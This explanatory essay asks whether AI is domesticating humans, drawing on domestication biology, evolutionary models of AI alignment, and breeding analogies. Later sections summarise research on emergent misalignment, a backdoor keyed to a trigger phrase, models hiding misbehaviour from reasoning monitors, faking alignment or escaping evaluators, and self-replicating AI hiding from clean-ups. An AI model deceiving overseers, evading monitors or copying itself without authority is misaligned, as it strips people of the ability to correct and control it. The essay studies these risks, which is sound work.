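AI has not domesticated anyone by the strictest biological definition. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* quotes Juliet Clutton-Brock's definition of a domestic animal as one bred in captivity by a human community that controls its breeding, territory and food supply. Even if the definition allowed the keeper to be a machine, no AI system controls who has children. Dating apps affect who meets whom, but users still choose whom to marry and whether to start a family.

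Another approach identifies domestication by traits that many domesticated species share, and by this standard people may already be domesticated. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* compares four versions of the idea. One is that people selected against aggression in their own groups, and another is that settled, man-made surroundings changed human bodies. In all four versions people domesticated themselves, and none involves AI.

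AI might still affect human evolution without controlling who breeds. Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, reviewed how everyday use of AI might do this in *The Quarterly Review of Biology* in 2024, setting aside dramatic events such as human extinction. In Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, he compares this to the early domestication of dogs. People chased away or killed the more aggressive wolves that hung around them, which gradually produced tamer animals without anyone planning it. AI could likewise affect who has children, for example if artificial companions leave some people less interested in finding a partner.

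Brooks predicts selection on attention span, personality and susceptibility to mood disorders. He also thinks human brains may shrink faster. He says they have already shrunk over recent millennia, as writing and shared knowledge reduced what each person had to remember, although some anthropologists dispute this. Smaller brains would make births safer, and people could still do remarkable things "as long as they can access the AI". Such people would be much more like the silkworm, because they would have inherited their dependence.

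Brooks concludes that AI's genetic effects on humans are likely to be small compared with its effects on individual lives, happiness and culture, according to Neuroscience News' *How AI Could Shape Human Evolution in Subtle Yet Profound Ways*. He also stresses that such predictions are speculative.

Genetic changes would probably also be slow. *Pan-Evo* points out that gene variants for traits such as small brains are usually rare and recessive, so selection could take thousands of generations to make them much more common. A recessive variant makes a difference only in people who inherit two copies. If its frequency is *q*, and those people have a fraction *s* more children, then *q* grows by roughly *sq*² per generation. With an advantage of 1 per cent, the frequency would take about 5,000 generations, or over 100,000 years, to rise from 1 to 2 per cent. Traits that depend on many common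 variants can change faster. The Russian foxes became tame within decades, but geneticists let only the tamest breed, a kind of selection that people do not face.

Dependence can develop without genetic change, however. An orangutan raised in captivity has the same genes as a wild one, but people may have to spend years teaching it to find food before they can release it. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which people let AI decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, until they become "happy slaves". Hendrycks adds that people who rely on AI for company will resist switching it off, even if it becomes dangerous in other ways. All of this could happen within one lifetime and could be enough for people to meet all three conditions.

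Learned dependence is easier to undo than inherited dependence. Teaching can't make a domesticated silk moth fly, but a person who has forgotten how to read a map can learn again if somebody still teaches it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to invest less in a skill as soon as they think a machine will take it over, which may be well before the machine can do the job.

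## The view that each depends on the other

The two views so far disagree about who the keeper is, but both assume there is one. Some writers think that assumption is wrong. Bees and flowers need each other, and nobody asks which is in charge. If people and AI systems also shape and need each other, it may make as little sense to ask which is domesticating the other.

### Wheat and its farmers

In his 1984 book on the origins of agriculture, the archaeologist David Rindos asked whether people domesticated grasses or grasses domesticated people. He called agriculture "a type of animal-plant relationship" (quoted in Salon, 2022). According to Spengler and colleagues, he answered that one could just as well say the plants chose people to protect and spread them.

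Many wild ancestors of modern crops depended on animals to spread their seeds, and they lost some of these animals when large species died out. Spengler argues that people then took on the role of spreading the seeds. Farmers gathered more grain from wheat plants that held on to it until harvest, so they sowed more of that grain the next year. Such plants became common, which didn't require any choice by the plants or planning by the farmers.

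The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the idea its best-known form: "We did not domesticate wheat. It domesticated us." Krimpedia's encyclopedia entry *Yuval Harari* quotes the line and gives his reasons for thinking that wheat benefited more than people did. Farming usually brought people longer hours, poorer food and more disease.

An obvious objection is that wheat intends nothing, but Rindos thought that the first farmers didn't intend much either. According to Yee's (1994) review of his book, *The Origins of Agriculture*, Rindos wanted to weaken the "paradigm of consciousness", the insistence that deliberate changes in behaviour must explain farming. Spengler and colleagues say that archaeologists of the time essentially forced Rindos out of academia, though his ideas have since come back into favour.

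The objection is stronger if it concerns decisions rather than intentions. Farmers needed wheat, and once their numbers had grown they couldn't all go back to foraging, so they met two of the three conditions. But wheat has no discretion, because a crop can fail but can't give its grain to one family and withhold it from another. Landlords and tax collectors could do that. AI systems are much less like wheat in this respect, since a bank's system can grant a loan to one customer and refuse the next.

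Two species can also need each other while most of the change happens in one of them. Wheat has changed a great deal since people began to farm it, but Spengler and colleagues say that researchers have struggled to find human traits that evolved in response. They say one of the few clear examples left is extra amylase, an enzyme that digests starch, in the saliva of some farming populations.

Mutual benefit also doesn't rule out a keeper. Zeder (2015), in *Core questions in domestication research*, defines domestication as a mutualism in which both parties evolve together, but still calls one the domesticator and the other the domesticate. A shepherd and his sheep both benefit from the arrangement, but the shepherd decides when the sheep are slaughtered.

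### One individual instead of two

In a 2025 article in *PNAS*, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and AI could eventually become a single evolutionary individual. Biologists use this term for anything that reproduces as a whole and that natural selection can act on as a whole. A human body is one example. Its cells descend from cells that once lived and reproduced alone, but now they mostly succeed or fail together.

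Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) says AI could become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual", with people as its subcomponents. Its main precedent is the eukaryotic cell, the kind that makes up animals and plants, which began when two independent microbes joined. It also says it is hard to predict whether such a change would be adaptive, and calls for studying past transitions so that people can steer this one and keep their agency.

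To become one individual, people and AI would have to reproduce as a pair, not just depend on each other. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that this could be surprisingly easy to arrange, because copying the algorithms on parents' AI devices to their children's devices would be enough. If some assistants helped their families raise more children than other assistants did, and each child received a copy of the parents' assistant, the more helpful assistants would spread along with the families, and selection would act on the combination.

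Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that even if people and AI became one evolutionary individual, they would need some further organisation to become one thinker.

### Products that escape their makers

The microbes that formed the eukaryotic cell came from separate lineages, whereas people made AI. Rainey (2026) addresses this difference in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, asking whether a lineage can produce a new component from within itself and then form a larger individual with it.

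Most things a lineage makes stay under its control or at least depend on it. When a cell accidentally copies a gene, the spare copy may take on a new function, but it remains part of the same organism. Language has changed human life enormously, but it disappears if nobody speaks it.

Transmissible cancers are an exception. A tumour normally dies with the animal it grew in, but the cells of a few cancers pass from one animal to another and survive after the first animal dies. One spreads between dogs, mainly when they mate. Another spreads between Tasmanian devils when they bite each other's faces, and others infect shellfish. Each began as an animal's own cells and became a separate lineage that mutates and evolves at the expense of the animals it infects.

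This tumour is probably the closest biological precedent for a keeper built by the creatures it keeps, but it is only a partial one. Dogs made the tumour, and making it gave them no control over it, which counts against the idea that a maker always controls its product. However, dogs don't need the tumour and it provides them with nothing, so it is a parasite rather than a keeper. The case is therefore not evidence of what happens when a maker comes to rely on its product.

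An escaped lineage can also become useful again. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited a group of other cells sometimes became the group's way of reproducing, much like an animal's eggs and sperm.

Rainey describes three routes by which people and AI might become more closely joined:

1. AI systems persist and change without reproducing, as current language models roughly do when developers retrain them. They affect which people do well, but only the people reproduce.
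2. AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves, then form partnerships with people. As in other partnerships between species, each side would need ways to stop the other from cheating.
3. Parents pass AI systems on to their children, so that families inherit the combination.

Only the second and third could produce a new individual, because the combination in the first has no offspring. Rainey also thinks something similar could happen to companies, which compete but don't ordinarily have offspring that resemble them. If a company's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy the system into a new company and recruit staff to work with it. Such companies would tend to hire and keep people who complied with the system.

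One of the two microbes gave rise to the cell's nucleus, which regulates much of what the cell does. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and has lost most of its genes. Each came to depend on the other, but they didn't end up with equal control. Rainey sees no guarantee that the lineage that starts such a transition will finish in charge, and he says that having made AI "would confer no protection" on people.

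According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey sets out the conditions for such a transition but does not predict that it will happen. The third route would also be slow, because human generations last 25 years or more, while developers replace AI models within months. In the meantime, a more pressing question is whether AI's need for people gives people any protection.

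### Whether needing people makes AI serve them

AI systems currently need a lot of human upkeep. People run the power stations, replace broken chips, repair the cooling systems and pay the bills. Butler thought such a need would make machines kind. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to work out when he would be right.

They find that needing people isn't enough for selection to favour helping them. Suppose one of two competing AI lineages spends some of its resources on improving public health. Healthier people are better at maintaining the electricity grid, but both lineages use the grid. The lineage that did nothing for public health gets the same benefit and has more resources left to copy itself, so it grows faster. Selection favours helping people only if people give more help to the lineage that helped them than to its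 rivals.

Lo and Zhao think this could happen after a shared failure. Copies of one model have the same weights and often run in the same data centres, so a single fault could stop them all at once. If people then restored only the copies that had served them, serving people would be a kind of insurance against staying switched off.

In the model, a copy is either *aligned*, using part of its resources to provide a service to people, or *self-directed*, using all of them to make more copies. Alignment here means behaviour that benefits people, whatever goes on inside the system. Each lineage has a fixed share of aligned copies, *f*, and selection favours the share that gives the highest growth over many periods of training and use.

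### A worked example

The numbers in this example are this report's own, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose that, on average, four periods in five are normal. In a normal period, each self-directed copy becomes three, and each aligned copy becomes two because it spends a third of its resources on people. In the remaining periods, a failure stops every copy, and people restore all the aligned copies but none of the self-directed ones.

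In a normal period, the lineage grows by a factor of 2*f* + 3(1 − *f*), which is 3 − *f*. In a failure, it shrinks to a fraction *f* of its former size. Because growth multiplies from one period to the next, the long-run rate is an average of logarithms:

0.8 ln(3 − *f*) + 0.2 ln(*f*)

The slope of this expression is 0.2/*f* − 0.8/(3 − *f*), which is zero at *f* = 0.6. A lineage with this mix grows by about 82 per cent per period in the long run, compared with 74 per cent for an entirely aligned one. An entirely self-directed lineage would leave more copies per period on average than either, but the first failure would wipe it out.

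Now suppose that self-directed copies can restore a share *r* of themselves without human help. After a failure the lineage keeps *f* + *r*(1 − *f*) of its copies, and the best mix becomes

*f* = 0.6 − 0.8*r*/(1 − *r*)

If self-directed copies can restore a fifth of themselves, the best share of aligned copies falls to 0.4. It reaches zero when *r*, the fraction they can restore, is 3/7. At that point a failure still destroys more than half of the self-directed copies, so human help would still be valuable to them, but not enough to make up for what is lost by serving people.

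Careless restoration has a similar effect. Suppose again that AI can't restore itself, but people sometimes restore the wrong copies. The best share is 0.5 if they restore nine in ten of the aligned copies and one in ten of the others, and zero if they restore seven in ten and three in ten.

### The general formulas

In Lo and Zhao's general version, a failure happens with probability *p*, and an aligned copy gives up a share *c* of its resources. People restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help. A copy that people restore leaves *h*_H copies after a failure, and every copy leaves a further *h*_A through the lineage's own repairs. If a self-directed copy leaves *m* copies in a normal period, the lineage's growth rate is

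*p* ln[*h*_A + (1 − *s*)*h*_H + (2*s* − 1)*h*_H *f*] + (1 − *p*) ln[*m*(1 − *cf*)]

When *s* is above one half, this is highest at

*f** = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*h*_A/*h*_H)/(2*s* − 1)

Zero alignment is best if the result is negative, and full alignment is best if it is above one. The term *p*/*c* is the insurance value of serving people. The next term subtracts the help that self-directed copies get by mistake, and the last subtracts what the lineage can do for itself.

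Selection favours some alignment only if people target their help accurately enough:

*s* > [(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *h*_A/*h*_H) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*]

Equivalently, the lineage must not be too good at repairing itself:

*h*_A/*h*_H < (2*s* − 1)*p*/[(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*)

In the worked example, these limits are 0.7 for accuracy when AI can't repair itself, and 0.75 for self-repair when people make no mistakes. (When *r* is 3/7, people supply the other 4/7 of an aligned copy's restoration, and 3/7 divided by 4/7 is 0.75.)

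The limits are tighter if failures are rarer, because an AI lineage that almost never fails gains little from human repairs. With a failure in 2 per cent of periods and a penalty of 10 per cent, alignment disappears once the lineage's own repairs reach about a fifth of what people supply, however accurate people are. Even if AI can't repair itself at all, people's judgements have to be correct about 86 per cent of the time for alignment to persist.

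### How the protection could disappear

Better technology could reduce AI's need for human help. In the worked example, an aligned copy gives up one new copy in a normal period to save one copy in a failure. If the same resources spent on backup power and automated repair saved more than one copy, the most successful lineage would stop serving people altogether. Lo and Zhao find that this switch is abrupt, because a lineage does best by relying entirely on whichever protection against failures saves more copies for the same resources.

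AI's dependence on people could also shrink without any new technology. If people can repair only so many copies, each copy gets less help as the AI population grows. A lineage that can keep growing without help will eventually become so large that people do only a trivial share of its repairs.

People might also stop targeting their help. Checking which systems have served people well takes time and money, but everyone benefits from the results, including those who never check. In the model, if the benefits are shared equally, natural selection removes the people who check. Checkers can survive if they keep some of the benefit for themselves, but sometimes only when there are already enough of them. Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited human trait, which is hard to believe over the short history of AI. But the problem can arise without genes. For example, when one hospital pays for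 a careful audit of an AI supplier, every other hospital benefits too.

Dependence could make targeting worse in a way the model doesn't include. People tend to restore what they can't do without, whether or not it has treated them well, so they could give an indispensable system like the one in Hendrycks's example the same protection as a helpful one.

### When some service isn't enough

Even if selection favours some service to people, it may not favour enough. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises the growth of the human population and self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant. The share of alignment that people need in order to survive is then

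*f*_req = (β₋ − γ/Λ)/(β₊ + β₋)

Here β₊ is the benefit from aligned activity, β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity, γ is how fast the human population would grow without AI, and Λ is the upper limit on AI's influence. If there is no limit, γ/Λ is zero. If the harm and the benefit are also equally strong, people need at least half of AI activity to be aligned.

In the worked example, a lineage that could restore a fifth of itself had a best share of 0.4. Under these assumptions, selection would keep favouring substantial service to people while the human population died out.

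The result is better for people if AI can't repair itself at all and people's ability to repair it falls with their numbers. As people decline, AI recovers less well from each failure, and its influence shrinks until people can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that if AI's influence has an upper limit, AI can't drive the human population to zero. This partly supports Butler, although the protection has little to do with kindness. Similarly, foxes that eat too many rabbits go hungry, which protects rabbits as a species but does little for any particular rabbit.

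Between these extremes, luck can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran two simulations with the same starting point and settings that differed only in when failures occurred. In one, five failures in the first human generation slowed the AI population's growth enough for the human population to grow. This increased people's ability to repair AI, which made serving them more worthwhile. In the other, with only one failure, the AI population grew too fast and people died out. In 52 per cent of 1,000 such runs, alignment reached the required level within ten human generations.

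### How far to trust the model

Lo and Zhao offer their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved. They know of no record of failures from which to estimate *p*. They also haven't measured how far AI can maintain itself, so they can't use the model to predict when people's help would stop mattering.

To test how much their result depended on the values they chose, Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations, assuming that AI couldn't repair itself. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in only 2.4 per cent of them. The ranges for these values were guesses, so this figure is not the probability that humans survive. It mostly shows how much the result depends on those guesses, and it rose to 99.7 per cent when Lo and Zhao made four of the ranges more favourable at once.

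The low figure also assumes that people help AI only after failures, but people pay for AI services continually, and pay more for the ones they like. If a reward in normal periods adds a share *B* to what a copy can produce, and (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least as large as *c*, selection favours full alignment even if failures are rare. With *B* at 0.2, the 2.4 per cent becomes 36.4 per cent. This is the most hopeful part of the model, and regular payment is closer to how AI companies earn money than rescue after a disaster. But the result depends on customers preferring what is good for them over flattery.

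Another questionable assumption is that the copies in a lineage act independently, so that some serve people while others don't. Copies of the same model may well all behave alike. If they do, a lineage can't mix the two behaviors, and its best policy is for either all copies to serve people or none. In the worked example, full alignment would then lose its advantage once self-directed copies could restore about a fifth of themselves, rather than three sevenths.

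Selection in the model can also be very slow. In three simulations of what happens after human control ends, the AI population typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to its final mix. Developers can change AI much faster than that, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the companies and other organisations that build and deploy it might alter the results. The model is therefore better at showing why need alone doesn't protect people than at predicting what AI will do. (Lo and Zhao disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend the model and to help derive several results, which is at least in keeping with the subject.)

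### Control while it lasts

People can influence AI before a failure happens because, for now, they decide which systems to copy. Lo and Zhao model this influence as a penalty that reduces the number of copies a badly behaved system can leave. If the penalty is weak, serving people still puts a system at a disadvantage. A very harsh penalty can backfire because evaluators sometimes mistakenly punish aligned systems. Faking good behaviour or escaping the evaluators may then work better than behaving well.

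In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, serving people uses 10 per cent of a system's resources, pretending to serve them uses 15 per cent, escaping control uses 20 per cent, and evaluators are wrong a tenth of the time. Honest service does best only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's copies. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which strongly penalising models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning led them to hide it.

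If control ended and people helped all systems equally, the gains would gradually disappear. If serving people reduced a system's reproduction by 5 per cent per generation, and there were 50 AI generations to each human one, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value within one human generation.

Control also requires people who can manage without AI. Lo and Zhao assume that keeping this ability reduces people's growth by a share *c*_H in ordinary times and helps only when AI fails badly, which happens with probability *p*_H in each human generation. The share of independence that selection favours is *p*_H/*c*_H, up to a maximum of one. If the reduction is 30 per cent and the chance of failure is 3 per cent, the favoured share is one tenth. In the model, people's power to penalise AI falls in proportion to this share, so more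 reliable AI leaves them less able to control it.

This can happen faster than human evolution, because managers can make the same calculation in an afternoon. A company that stops training staff to work without its AI system saves money every year until the system fails.

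## Whether building and training AI keeps people in charge

A company that can't operate without its AI system might be reassured that people built the system. Unlike sheep, which didn't design their shepherds, people ought to be able to design a keeper that suits them.

But building something gives people several kinds of power, and they can lose some while keeping others. A woman who breeds guard dogs chooses what to breed for, such as barking at strangers, but she may not know everything about the dogs she gets, and a good barker may turn out to bite children. She also decides which dogs to breed next, but only until she sells the kennels or leaves the job to a manager. AI developers likewise choose what to train a model to do, but they don't always know what else it has learned, and they could hand decisions about the next model to other people or to AI.

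### The Russian foxes

The tame Russian foxes are the best-known case of a breeder getting the trait he wanted and many other changes as well. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes to see whether selecting for tameness would reproduce the changes that turned wolves into dogs. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, he started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. He bred only foxes that were friendly to an experimenter, for example by whining and wagging their tails. These were about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females in each generation.

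Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev, reported in 1999 that 18 per cent of the pups in the tenth generation belonged to the tamest class, which sought out people and licked them as dogs do. The figure was 35 per cent by the twentieth generation and between 70 and 80 per cent by the time she wrote.

The breeders chose foxes only for their behaviour, but the foxes changed in other ways too. *Human Social Evolution* lists shorter legs, tails and snouts, floppy ears, curly tails, new coat patterns, and less strictly seasonal mating. Belyaev had expected some changes of this kind.

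The Price equation applies to any trait that goes along with having more pups, even if the breeder ignores it. Suppose 20 of 100 foxes are tame and only those breed. Half of the tame foxes have a white patch, but only 10 of the other 80 do. If pups take after their parents, the share with a white patch rises from 20 to 50 per cent in one generation, although nobody selected for the patch.

The equation doesn't explain why the tame foxes had more white patches. The same genes might affect both behaviour and colour, or a few of the founders might by chance have been both tame and patched. Much of the later criticism of the experiment concerns this question.

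Belyaev started with foxes whose ancestors breeders had kept in captivity for about 50 years. *Being a Dog* traces them to a Canadian farm population selected for docility over more than 50 generations. According to *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, the very rapid early increase in tameness strongly suggests that Belyaev's experiment selected among gene variants the founding foxes already carried. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the history of the Canadian stock and argued that some of the famous changes had appeared on fur farms long before Belyaev began.

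They also thought that other scientists had overstated the "domestication syndrome", the set of traits, such as floppy ears and short snouts, that domesticated mammals supposedly share. Some researchers accept the syndrome but doubt that tameness causes it. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes the syndrome to changes in how animals reproduce under domestication.

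The breeders selected for tameness and got it within a few decades, and this criticism casts little doubt on that. The critics argue that the side effects may have depended on the genes the founding foxes carried, so a breeder who started with different foxes might have got different side effects.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Like animal breeders, AI developers start with something already shaped by a long history. A model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains it to be helpful, and nobody has a complete list of what it has learned.

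The insecure-code study mentioned earlier, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is a good example of what this can lead to. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. The examples contained nothing about politics, people or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

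The researchers classed about a fifth of the answers from the model trained on insecure code as misaligned, on a selected set of questions. Some answers recommended that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to someone who had only said they were bored. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the misaligned answers almost disappeared. The flawed code was the same, so the model had apparently learned from the context of the requests, perhaps that it was the kind of assistant that deceives people.

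The figure of a fifth comes from questions the researchers had picked that tended to bring out the effect, and bad answers were much rarer on a wider set. Another model graded the answers. The effect was also weaker in some other models. Saying that AI should enslave people is very different from acting on it, and developers don't normally train their products to sabotage customers' code.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions mostly when the phrase was present, so it would have seemed fairly ordinary to a tester who didn't know the phrase.

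### Whether training is more precise than breeding

People who defend the comparison with breeding reply that developers have much better tools than breeders. A developer can show a model billions of examples of the behaviour wanted, and no breeder could produce a dog that spoke English. They also cite evidence that neural networks, which include language models, tend to learn simple patterns that fit their training examples. If so, a model that behaves well on a huge range of examples is unlikely to have learned a bizarre rule that happens to agree with all of them.

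Side effects of training may also be easier to reverse than side effects of breeding, such as the curled tails of domesticated foxes. In a follow-up to the insecure-code study, researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that was associated with the bad answers and also appeared when the model read the words of morally dubious characters. They restored good behaviour by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

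This seems to me too strong a comparison to dismiss, but it helps only with problems that somebody has noticed.

A critic of comparing AI training to animal breeding illustrates the objection with tigers. Tigers are bright orange, but they can hide in a green forest because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made them hard for deer to see, but not for animals that can distinguish the two colours. Developers' tests may similarly leave a model free to vary in ways the tests can't detect. Dog breeders, by contrast, start with a familiar animal, which limits how strange the puppies can be.

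Both sides have a point and disagree less than they seem to. Even if training is precise, developers have to know which examples and scores would define what people want.

Knowing about a side effect isn't always enough to prevent it either. Bulldog breeders have long known that flat faces cause breathing problems, but many still breed flat-faced dogs because buyers like the look.

### What tests can miss

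*Reply to Boudry* (2026), by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who also wrote *Evolvable AI*, argues that even human-controlled breeding of AI can go wrong. They say people will inevitably judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", meaning how they behave rather than how they work inside, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out.

Tests can miss a rare failure that then happens often in ordinary use. If a model fails with probability *q* each time someone uses it, the chance that *n* independent tests all go well is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. If people then use the model ten million times a day, it will fail about a hundred times a day. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use, which the experiment with the hidden phrase gives some reason to doubt.

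In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry repeats his point that breeders always worked without understanding the genetics, though he accepts that doing the same with AI is "not without risk". He is right about the history, but a model that turns out badly could harm more people than a dog that bites those near it, because a company may run the same model for millions of customers at once.

A faster way of finding improvements can do more harm if the test for improvement is wrong. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares lineages that change only by natural selection with those that also learn and those that generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. The last kind adapts fastest when learning works well. But if the evaluator choosing among the variants has the wrong target, generating more of them only brings the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner.

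In their model, one of two conditions holds in each generation, and only the members whose behaviour suits it leave offspring. Think of plants that do well in either dry years or wet ones. If a fraction *p* of years are dry, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction *p* of its members suit dry years. A lineage with a fraction *f* instead loses, on average,

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)]

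from its logarithmic growth rate in each generation.

Suppose that 80 per cent of years are dry and 90 per cent of the plants suit dry years. The loss is about 0.04. Now suppose an evaluator wrongly believes that only 60 per cent of years are dry, and selects plants accordingly. The evaluator's scores improve steadily until 60 per cent of the plants suit dry years, but by then the real loss has risen to about 0.09. Someone who saw only the scores would think the selection was working.

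Natural selection can eventually correct the mistake, because lineages with the wrong behaviour grow more slowly, but Lo and Zhao find that this may take a long time. The result is purely theoretical, and real developers can notice trouble and change their tests. But it explains why a faster way of improving AI isn't necessarily a better way of controlling it.

### Breeding for intelligence

Developers could also test for exactly what they want and still weaken their own control. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports a comparison from *Evolvable AI* between farm breeding and AI development. Farmers have mostly bred animals and plants for traits that don't affect people's ability to control the organisms' reproduction, such as more milk or larger ears of corn. But developers want AI systems to be more intelligent, and intelligence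 may help a system deceive people or escape.

Boudry replies that programmers have made chess computers cleverer for decades without making them any harder to control. He thinks a wish to dominate must come from deliberate programming or many generations of blind selection, not from intelligence alone.

The chess computer is a weak example because it can only choose moves. Nobody gives it passwords or asks it to repair a server. Boudry may still be right about the wish to dominate, but a system can become harder to control without that wish. A very good accountant who handles all of a family's money is harder to supervise than a bad one because the family can't follow what he is doing.

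Müller and colleagues also object that developers are not the only breeders. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, anyone with suitable computers can copy and modify the model. A social media platform may then favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour versions that are good at breaking into computers. Boudry points out that people bred most crops and dogs this way, through thousands of separate and often unconscious decisions. He thinks so many different preferences make it less likely that every lineage will develop the same dangerous trait.

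Variety among breeders gives some protection against traits that only some of them want. Dogs come in many shapes because people wanted them for many purposes. But dairy farmers in different countries all wanted more milk, and their cows now give more of it. Nearly everyone who chooses an AI system wants it to be capable, so variety among the choosers gives little protection against whatever comes with capability.

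### How much AI research AI does

So far, people have decided which models to build. They may make fewer of these decisions as AI takes over more of the work of making AI.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The estimate uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

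Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated or led in more than 90 per cent. It didn't reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

The rise is striking, but the measure is rough. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal records, such as Slack messages, and describes it as a prototype. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so they may have overrated Claude's contribution. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, and that they will monitor measures like these.

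One case suggests that outside review can be useful. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were being used. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and said that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

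Even an AI system that did most of the labour in a research project might not be able to do good research by itself. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it is much worse at choosing goals. Anthropic compares this difference to the stages of an employee's career. A new engineer fixes a broken button when told to, a more experienced one works out why a network is slow, and the most senior ones decide what the team should build next.

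People seem to have kept the part of the job that matters most for control, which is choosing goals. Developers even paused some AI training in 2026. But choosing goals gives people less control if they can't check the work. When a minister picks one of three policies drafted by officials, the officials may have made a more important decision by leaving out a fourth.

According to Anthropic's monitoring figures, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reached a person. This may be a sensible use of people's time, but it means people mostly supervise AI by relying on other software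 to select what they review.

### The argument about feral AI

People would lose more control over what comes next if AI systems began to reproduce by themselves. Müller and colleagues distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems copy themselves and the copies that spread best become common. Boudry calls the second scenario going feral.

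They agree that parasites tend to evolve in an ecosystem. Both discuss Tierra, an experiment in which small computer programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody told the programs to cheat, and they were far too simple to want anything, but parasites evolved that copied themselves by using other programs. Further parasites then evolved to exploit the first ones.

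They also agree that such a population would be hard to get rid of. Müller and colleagues compare it to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics. Suppose that a million copies of an AI system have escaped, and a thousand of them are good at hiding. Each clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of those that hide. After two clean-ups, about 100 ordinary copies and 250 hidden ones are left, so most of the remaining copies are the kind that is hardest to find.

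They disagree mainly about how near this is. Müller and colleagues think current research is gradually moving towards it. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and successful versions produce others. Boudry answers that the agents are still domesticated, because people chose the coding tests that determine which versions succeed.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers and made unauthorised copies of themselves there. They accept that this ability didn't evolve, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

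Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about deception. They think deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to reproduce. Boudry says language models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories the way people would. A moth whose wings imitate an owl's eyes doesn't know what it is doing, but the imitation helps its genes spread. He argues that a language model has no comparable stake, since fooling people has no effect on its future copies.

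This last claim seems doubtful. If developers keep copying a model because its faults don't show in tests, its future copies depend on whom it fools. The model needn't intend to fool anyone, just as the moth doesn't.

Boudry also doubts that feral AI would be a catastrophe, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and people have been fighting computer viruses for decades without a disaster. But computer viruses are not a very close precedent, since few evolve without a programmer's help, and many hosts that survive their parasites are left in poor health.

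He expects people to use docile AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. This might well work, but it would give people another reason to need AI. They would need it for protection from feral systems descended from docile ones, much as sheep need a shepherd partly for protection from wolves.

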